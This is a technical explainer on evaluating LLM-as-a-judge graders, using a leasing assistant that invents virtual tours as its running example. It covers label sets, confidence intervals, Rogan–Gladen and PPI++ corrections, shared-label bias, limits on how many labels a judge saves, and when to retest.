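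Each added judge costs money to run and also adds false alarms. If ten judges each correctly pass 95% of good replies and their errors are independent, the chance that a good reply passes all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. When managers want one number, the FAQ suggests reporting the share of examples that pass every check. Here that share would be about 60% even if the assistant never made a mistake. A team should therefore add a judge only when the failure it checks for matters enough to justify the extra false alarms.

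### Finding out what a judge needs to see

A narrow judge rarely needs the whole trace, but it can be hard to guess which parts it needs. The hamel.dev FAQ recommends an *ablation study*, removing one piece of information at a time and comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels. Suppose a team does this for the tour judge, using 50 failures and 50 good replies.

| What the judge receives | Failures caught, out of 50 | Good replies passed, out of 50 |
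|---|---|---|
| Feature list, conversation, tool results and system prompt | 44 | 46 |
| All except the system prompt | 45 | 48 |
| All except the tool results | 44 | 47 |
| All except the earlier conversation | 37 | 46 |
| All except the feature list | 12 | 40 |

The feature list matters most. The earlier conversation also helps, probably because a reply such as "Yes, we do" is hard to interpret without the question. The system prompt and tool results seem unnecessary, so the team can try leaving them out, though the small improvements from doing so could easily be chance.

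Removing one piece at a time can mislead when two pieces contain the same fact. If the system prompt also said that tours were only in person, the judge might do just as well without the feature list or without the system prompt, but badly without both. So the team should rerun the judge after each removal before removing anything else.

### Where judges run

Before a release, a team can run its judges on a fixed set of test conversations. The hamel.dev FAQ says these sets often grow to 100 or more examples and should cover important tasks, past failures and known edge cases. To check for the invented tour, the set could usefully include the same question about a property with virtual tours and one without. If the property without tours starts offering them, the team must update both the expected answer and the feature list.

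Because these tests run often, the FAQ recommends using code instead of judges wherever possible. It also suggests running a judge less often, or retiring it, once every example passes. An expensive judge may still be worth running before each release if it checks for a serious failure, such as revealing a client's confidential information.

Fixed tests contain only situations that somebody thought to include, so teams also run judges on a sample of live traffic, usually after the customer has received the reply. Husain and Shankar would almost never use an LLM judge to block replies, because it is slow and a false alarm stops a good answer from reaching the customer. The program that checks bookings against the feature list is fast and predictable enough to block replies.

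Teams can also use judges to select which traces people read. False alarms do less damage here, since each one takes only a little of a reviewer's time. But a team that reads only flagged traces will keep finding the kinds of failures its judges already check for. Customer complaints similarly leave out failures that customers don't notice.

The FAQ therefore recommends including some random traces in every batch. Suppose the leasing assistant starts inventing a parking service in 3% of conversations, and the team has judges only for tours and handoffs. If people read only flagged traces, they will miss the new failure unless it occurs in a conversation flagged for another problem. A team that reads 20 random traces a week has a 46% chance of seeing it in the first week and a 91% chance within four weeks.

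Changes in the product or its users create new failures too. Shankar says in *How to Master AI Evals* that she runs judges on a sample of her product's traces every week or so, and that every few weeks she finds people using the product for a new type of document. The FAQ recommends reviewing at least 100 new traces every two to four weeks, and again after a major change such as a new model. Yan likewise argues that teams with automatic judges still need to sample and label outputs regularly.

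A team can also read random traces to find the failures that an existing judge misses. Reading flagged traces shows the team how many of the flags were wrong, but to learn how many invented tours the judge approved, they have to read some of the replies it passed.

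## Testing a judge on expert labels and correcting its counts

Testing a judge on expert labels gives its catch rate and good-output pass rate. A team can use these rates to correct the failure rate the judge reports, though the correction is less precise than it looks.

### Three sets of labels

The hamel.dev FAQ recommends labelling 100 to 200 examples for each type of failure and dividing them into three sets. For the judge that checks for invented tours, the expert would label some replies that offer a tour the property doesn't give and some replies without this error.

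Between 10 and 20% of the examples go into a training set, which the team can draw on for examples in the judge's prompt. Another 40 to 45% form a development set. The team runs the judge on these, reads the cases where it disagrees with the expert, revises the prompt and tries again. The remaining 40 to 45% form a test set, which the team uses only once, after it has finished revising the prompt.

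The FAQ also suggests that the development and test sets each have 30 to 50 failures and 30 to 50 good outputs, when possible. Even the lower figure requires 2 × (30 + 30) = 120 labels for those two sets, so 100 labels are not enough to follow all of this advice. If 10 to 20% of all labels go to the training set, which supplies the prompt examples, the minimum total is about 133 to 150.

The test set has to stay separate because a team keeps the prompts that score well, and some score well by luck. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on the same 50 failures, and each prompt has a true catch rate of 80%. If the results varied independently, there would be a 63% chance that the best prompt caught at least 90%. Real prompts tend to miss the same replies, so the effect would be smaller, but the best prompt's score would still be too high on average. If the judge does much worse on the test set, the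 FAQ advises checking for this problem, called overfitting, and labelling a new test set before the next final check.

Finding enough failures can be harder than labelling them. If 5% of replies fail, someone would have to read about 1,200 random replies to find 60 failures, so most teams will use targeted searches instead. The choice of search affects the measured catch rate. A team that takes its failures only from replies the judge has flagged will measure a catch rate of 100%, because the test will contain no failures the judge missed. A search for "virtual tour" would leave out a promise to show someone an apartment by video call, which may be the kind of failure the judge misses.

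### How uncertain the two rates are

If the test set has 50 failures and the judge catches 40, the catch rate is 80%. Another 50 failures would probably give a different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For a measured share *p* from *n* examples, its limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

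| Failures caught | Measured catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 24 of 30 | 80% | 63% to 90% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| 160 of 200 | 80% | 74% to 85% |

So a team can learn from a test of the recommended size that its judge catches most failures, but not whether it misses one in ten or one in three. The test is also a weak basis for choosing between similar judges. If another judge caught the same 40 failures and four more, that would be only weak evidence that it was better, because when two equally good judges disagree on four failures, one of them will catch all four by chance one time in eight.

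### Why most flags can be false alarms

Both rates can look good while most of the judge's flags are wrong. Suppose a judge with a catch rate of 80% and a good-output pass rate of 95% grades 10,000 replies, of which 5% are failures. It catches 400 of the 500 failures and wrongly flags 475 of the 9,500 good replies. In total it flags 875 replies, or 8.75%, and 46% of those flags are correct.

| True failure rate | Share of replies flagged | Share of flags that are real |
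|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 80% |
| 5% | 8.75% | 46% |
| 1% | 5.75% | 14% |

The judge is the same in every row. At a failure rate of 20%, its false alarms balance the failures it misses, so the flagged share matches the true failure rate. Below 20% the flagged share is too high, and above 20% it is too low. The flagged share therefore also understates changes in the failure rate. If the team cut the failure rate from 5% to 1%, the flagged share would fall only from 8.75% to 5.75%.

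The flags can still be useful. A reviewer would find 400 failures in the 875 flagged replies, compared with about 44 in 875 random ones. But a team that reports 8.75% as its failure rate overstates the true rate by three quarters.

### Correcting the flagged share

If the team knows the judge's two rates, it can work backwards from the flagged share to the failure rate. Flags come from failures that the judge catches and good outputs that it wrongly flags:

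flagged share = failure rate × catch rate + (1 − failure rate) × (1 − good-output pass rate)

Solving this for the failure rate gives

failure rate = (flagged share + good-output pass rate − 1) / (catch rate + good-output pass rate − 1)

For the judge in the example, the formula gives (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0375 / 0.75, or 5%, which is the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

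The denominator, called Youden's J, is the rate at which the judge flags failures minus the rate at which it flags good outputs. It is zero for a judge that flags both at the same rate, such as one that can't tell which of two apartment buildings gives virtual tours. That judge flags the same share of replies whatever the failure rate, so the failure rate can't be estimated from that share.

A judge with a J just above zero is almost as bad. Suppose it catches 30% of failures and passes 75% of good replies, so J is 0.05. At a failure rate of 5%, it should flag 25.25% of replies. If it flags 26.25% instead, the formula gives a failure rate of 25%, and if it flags 24%, the formula gives −20%. Each one-point error in the flagged share becomes a 20-point error in the estimated failure rate, compared with 1.3 points for the better judge.

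### How precise the corrected figure is

The corrected failure rate is uncertain because a team estimates the judge's two rates from a limited number of labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, provide a confidence interval that takes this into account. The variance behind it is approximately

[*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *f*² *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *f*)² *g*(1 − *g*)/*m*₂] / (*c* + *g* − 1)²

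Here *s* is the share of *n* unlabelled replies that the judge flagged, *f* is the corrected failure rate, *c* is the catch rate measured on *m*₁ labelled failures, and *g* is the good-output pass rate measured on *m*₂ labelled good outputs. The published version also adjusts slightly for small samples.

Running the judge on more replies shrinks only the first term. With 50 labelled failures, 50 labelled good outputs and unlimited other replies, the interval around the corrected 5% runs from zero to more than 10%. The test set the FAQ recommends is therefore large enough to show roughly how good this judge is, but much too small for using the judge to measure how often a rare failure occurs.

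Almost all of this uncertainty comes from estimating the judge's pass rate on good outputs. When failures are rare, *f*² is tiny and (1 − *f*)² is close to one, so the exact catch rate hardly matters. If the catch rate were 67% instead of 80%, the same flagged share would give a failure rate of 6%. But if the pass rate on good outputs were 92% instead of 95%, that share would give a failure rate of 1%.

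Lee and colleagues therefore recommend choosing how many examples of each kind to label. After a small pilot, such as ten failures and ten good outputs, the team aims for

labelled failures ≈ labelled good outputs × *s*/(1 − *s*) × √((1 − *c*)/(1 − *g*))

With 200 labels and the judge in the example, the formula gives about 32 failures and 168 good outputs. The margin of error falls to about ±4.3 percentage points, from ±5.4 with 100 of each. The formula is awkward to apply because a team can't know whether a reply is a failure until someone has labelled it. But labelling 200 random replies would yield about 10 failures and 190 good outputs, and the margin would also be about ±4.3 points. Random labels are therefore fine for estimating how often a rare failure occurs, though ten failures are too few for a useful estimate of the catch rate.

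The team could also ignore the judge and count the failures among its 200 random labels. That gives a margin of about ±3.0 points, which is narrower than the corrected judge's margin.

Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the correction beats human labels alone. If a judge's two rates are equal, the condition implies that both must exceed about 85% for the correction ever to help, and about 96% when the failure rate is 5%. None of the seven judges they tested met the condition on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier set of comparisons.

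In 10,000 simulated tests at each of 21 accuracy levels, their interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, as intended, while an interval based on the raw score almost never did, except at a few levels.

### When the judge's error rates change

The correction assumes that the judge's rates on new replies are the same as in the test. These rates can change even if the judge doesn't, because its catch rate is an average over different kinds of failure, and the mix of failures can change.

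Suppose the judge catches 95% of invented tours when the reply uses the words "virtual tour" but only 35% when it describes a video call. If three quarters of the failures use those words, the overall catch rate is 80%. A revised assistant might describe video calls more often, so that only a quarter of its failures use those words. The overall catch rate would then be 50%, even though the judge's model and prompt haven't changed.

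Now suppose the failure rate has also doubled, from 5% to 10%. The judge flags 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 9.5% of replies. A team still using the judge's old rates would calculate (0.095 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75 = 6%. It would think the failure rate had risen by one percentage point instead of five.

A change in false alarms can cause the opposite mistake. If the good-output pass rate falls from 95% to 92% while everything else stays the same, the old correction gives a failure rate of 8.8% instead of 5%. The team might then spend weeks looking for a problem in the assistant when only the judge has changed.

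### Rivals to the Rogan–Gladen correction

*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the judge's count without estimating the judge's two error rates. It takes a random sample of replies labelled by experts and subtracts the experts' failure rate from the share the judge flagged. It then subtracts that difference from the share the judge flagged among all replies.

A tuned version, PPI++, starts from the experts' labels instead. Suppose experts find failures in 7% of 200 random replies, and the judge flags 11% of those replies but only 8.75% of all replies. The sample probably has a higher failure rate than the full set, so the experts' 7% is likely too high. PPI++ lowers it by a fraction of the gap between the judge's two figures. With a fraction of 0.45, the estimate is 7 + 0.45 × (8.75 − 11), or about 6%. The fraction is larger for a better judge and close to zero for a useless one, in which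 case the estimate stays close to the experts' 7%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that, with large samples, PPI++ is at least as precise as ordinary prediction-powered inference, which in turn is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. Applying their formulas to the judge in the example, with 200 random labels and an unlimited number of judge verdicts, gives these approximate margins:

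| Method | 95% margin around a failure rate of 5% |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±4.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.3 points |
| Experts' labels alone | ±3.0 points |
| PPI++ | ±2.5 points |

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on real votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using human labels for 10% of the comparisons. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen. Both were wider than the roughly 24 to 26 points that the 41 to 49 human labels alone would have given. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, had J values of only 0.14 to 0.46 on these comparisons, so their verdicts added little information.

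Lee and colleagues point out that Rogan–Gladen has an advantage when the labels are old. The failure rate can change, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Prediction-powered inference needs labels from the replies it is measuring, or from a set with the same mix. The next table shows the estimate each method would give if the team had labelled its replies when the failure rate was 5% and the rate had since risen to 10%.

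| Method, using the old labels | Judge's rates unchanged | Catch rate down to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 10% | 6% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 8.75% | 5.75% |
| PPI++ | 6.7% | 5.3% |

A team that can label a fresh random sample for every report should use PPI++. Rogan–Gladen is a reasonable choice for a team that has to reuse old labels and has good reason to think the judge's rates are stable. None of the methods can detect a fall in the judge's catch rate using only old labels.

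Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, propose another method, *constrained maximum likelihood*. It searches for the combination of failure rate, catch rate and false-alarm rate that makes the observed labels and verdicts most probable. The judge's catch and false-alarm rates must stay within 75% intervals around the values measured on the labelled examples, which stops the estimates from drifting to extreme values when labels are scarce.

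On two public datasets of toxic comments and unsafe replies, the method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%. If most of the error is random, adding about 10% more labels would have the same effect. A version that grouped the outputs by the judge's confidence and estimated each group separately reduced the error by up to about 30%, and the gains were largest when there were few labels.

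The limits may exclude the true rates. Shen and colleagues prove that fixing the judge's rates at slightly wrong values causes a bias that remains however much data a team collects. Their proof covers fixed values, not the intervals they used in practice. It also shows that when failures are rare, an error in the false-alarm rate causes more bias than an equal error in the catch rate. At a failure rate of 5%, it causes 19 times as much.

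### Using one set of labels for several models

Experts have less labeling to do if a team comparing models reuses the same labels to correct the judge's scores for every model. But Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that this correction can worsen the problem in the earlier example, where a judge that misses more of one chatbot's failures makes that chatbot look better.

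Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. Mistral Large judged the answers, and its J was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
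| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw scores ranked the wrong model higher. Correcting both models' scores with a shared correction more than doubled the apparent gap and gave an interval far from zero. With separate labels for each model, Rogan–Gladen gave an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the better model but overstated its lead, and its interval also missed the true value.

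Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and testing whether the two values differ. In biology they clearly did, so the test would have warned the team. On maths questions, the models were almost equally accurate and the test found no clear difference in J, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero. When two models are close in accuracy, a small undetected difference in J can be enough to produce a false winner.

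The check also removes much of the saving in labelling, because it requires labelled outputs from every model. Sharing labels makes more sense in later evaluations of models on which the team has already found the judge stable. Fiedler advises people who publish a corrected comparison to state the method, the number of labels and whether the models shared them, and to report the judge's two rates for each model with intervals. If J is low or differs between models, they should make a weaker claim rather than look for a method that gives a better answer.

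### How many labels a judge can save

PPI++ reduced the margin in the earlier table from ±3.0 to ±2.5 points, a small gain for an unlimited number of judge verdicts. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no other method of the same kind could have done better. The most a judge can multiply the value of each expert label is

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the expert labels. For the judge in the example, ρ² is about 0.33 and the factor is 1.5, so 200 labels can do the work of 300. Running the judge on a million more replies would not raise this limit.

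Dorner and colleagues' main theorem limits the factor to two when the judge's agreement with the experts is at least 50% but no higher than the share of outputs that are good. Such a judge can save at most half the labels. They had in mind new models that may be better at a task than the judge grading them. The theorem also applies to a product with rare failures if the judge agrees with the experts no more often than it would by passing everything. The judge in the example agrees with them 94.25% of the time, just below the 95% it would get by passing every reply.

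The proof assumes pass-or-fail labels and verdicts, expert labels on a random sample, and a method that is correct on average and doesn't use the content of the outputs. A judge can save more than half the labels if its task is much easier than the assistant's, as checking a reply against a complete list of tours may be. If this judge raised false alarms on 1% of good replies instead of 5%, its agreement would rise to 98% and the factor to 2.7.

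In tests on existing data, the factor mostly stayed within the limit of two. On multiple-choice questions, Dorner and colleagues found factors above two only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. When GPT-4 judged chatbot replies, the factor came close to two for some models but never reached it. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of firm verdicts raised the factor somewhat, but it stayed below two for models about as good as the judge.

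A judge can agree with experts often without reducing the number of expert labels a team needs. If 5% of replies fail, a judge that flagged 5% at random would report the correct failure rate and agree with the experts 90.5% of the time, but its verdicts would save no labels. The team couldn't know that the rate was right without checking it against expert labels.

The theorem limits how much a judge helps with counting failures, but not how much it helps people find them. The same judge that makes 200 labels as useful as 300 for counting lets a reviewer find failures about nine times as fast as reading at random.

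### Can a team screen judges without labels?

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, propose testing judges for consistency, which requires no human labels. They had judges compare every pair of six answers to each of 650 questions, once in each order. One measure is how often the verdict changes with the order. The other is how many verdicts would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, since a judge that prefers A to B and B to C shouldn't prefer C to A.

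Even the best judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases, where all six answers came from the same model. Across 13 judges, the two measures ranked the judges much as two benchmarks with known answers did, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.89. Feng and colleagues conclude that consistency can be used as a proxy for accuracy.

That conclusion is too strong for a team choosing a judge for its product. The 13 judges differed a lot in general ability, and a more capable model will usually be more consistent and more accurate. The correlation is little help in predicting which of two strong models will better recognise an invented tour.

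When each reply has one correct verdict, inconsistency proves that a judge makes mistakes. If a team runs a pass-or-fail judge twice on the same replies and the verdicts differ on 10% of them, one verdict in each differing pair must be wrong, so at least 5% of all the verdicts are wrong. But a perfectly consistent judge can still have any error rate. A judge that passes every reply always gives the same verdict, and a judge without a list of tours may approve the same invented tour a hundred times in a row. A team can therefore use consistency to discard bad judges without expert labels, but it needs those labels to find out whether the remaining judges are good.

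Feng and colleagues also object that human verdicts are inconsistent, as they were on about a third of the pairs in their hardest comparisons. This is a good reason to settle disputed labels before testing a judge, but it matters less when the expert only has to look up which tours a building offers.

### When to test again

A test result applies to one judge grading one kind of output by one standard. If any of these changes, a new test is needed, though the existing labels can sometimes be reused.

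| What changed | What the new test needs |
|---|---|
| The judge's model, prompt or inputs | A rerun on the existing labelled replies |
| The assistant's model or prompt | Expert labels on the assistant's new replies |
| The property's tours | An updated feature list, corrected labels and a rerun |
| The expert's standard | New labels for the affected replies and a rerun |

Rerunning a changed judge takes little effort, but each time the team uses the results to choose a prompt, the test set becomes more like a development set. After several rounds, the team needs a new test set.

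Some changes are harder to notice, such as a shift in what customers ask about. The hamel.dev FAQ recommends reviewing traces again after an incident, a rise in complaints or an unexplained change in the metrics. A team should test the judge at the same time, because the judge's errors may have changed rather than the product.

However, the metrics may not move much. When the catch rate fell to 50% and the failure rate doubled, the flagged share rose only from 8.75% to 9.5%. Reading passed replies would have shown the change much more clearly, because the share of them that were failures rose from about 1.1% to 5.5%. If an expert reads 100 random passed replies each month and the team retests the judge whenever at least four are failures, the team has about an 80% chance of noticing this change in the first month. The same rule would trigger an unnecessary test in about 3% of months without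 such a change.
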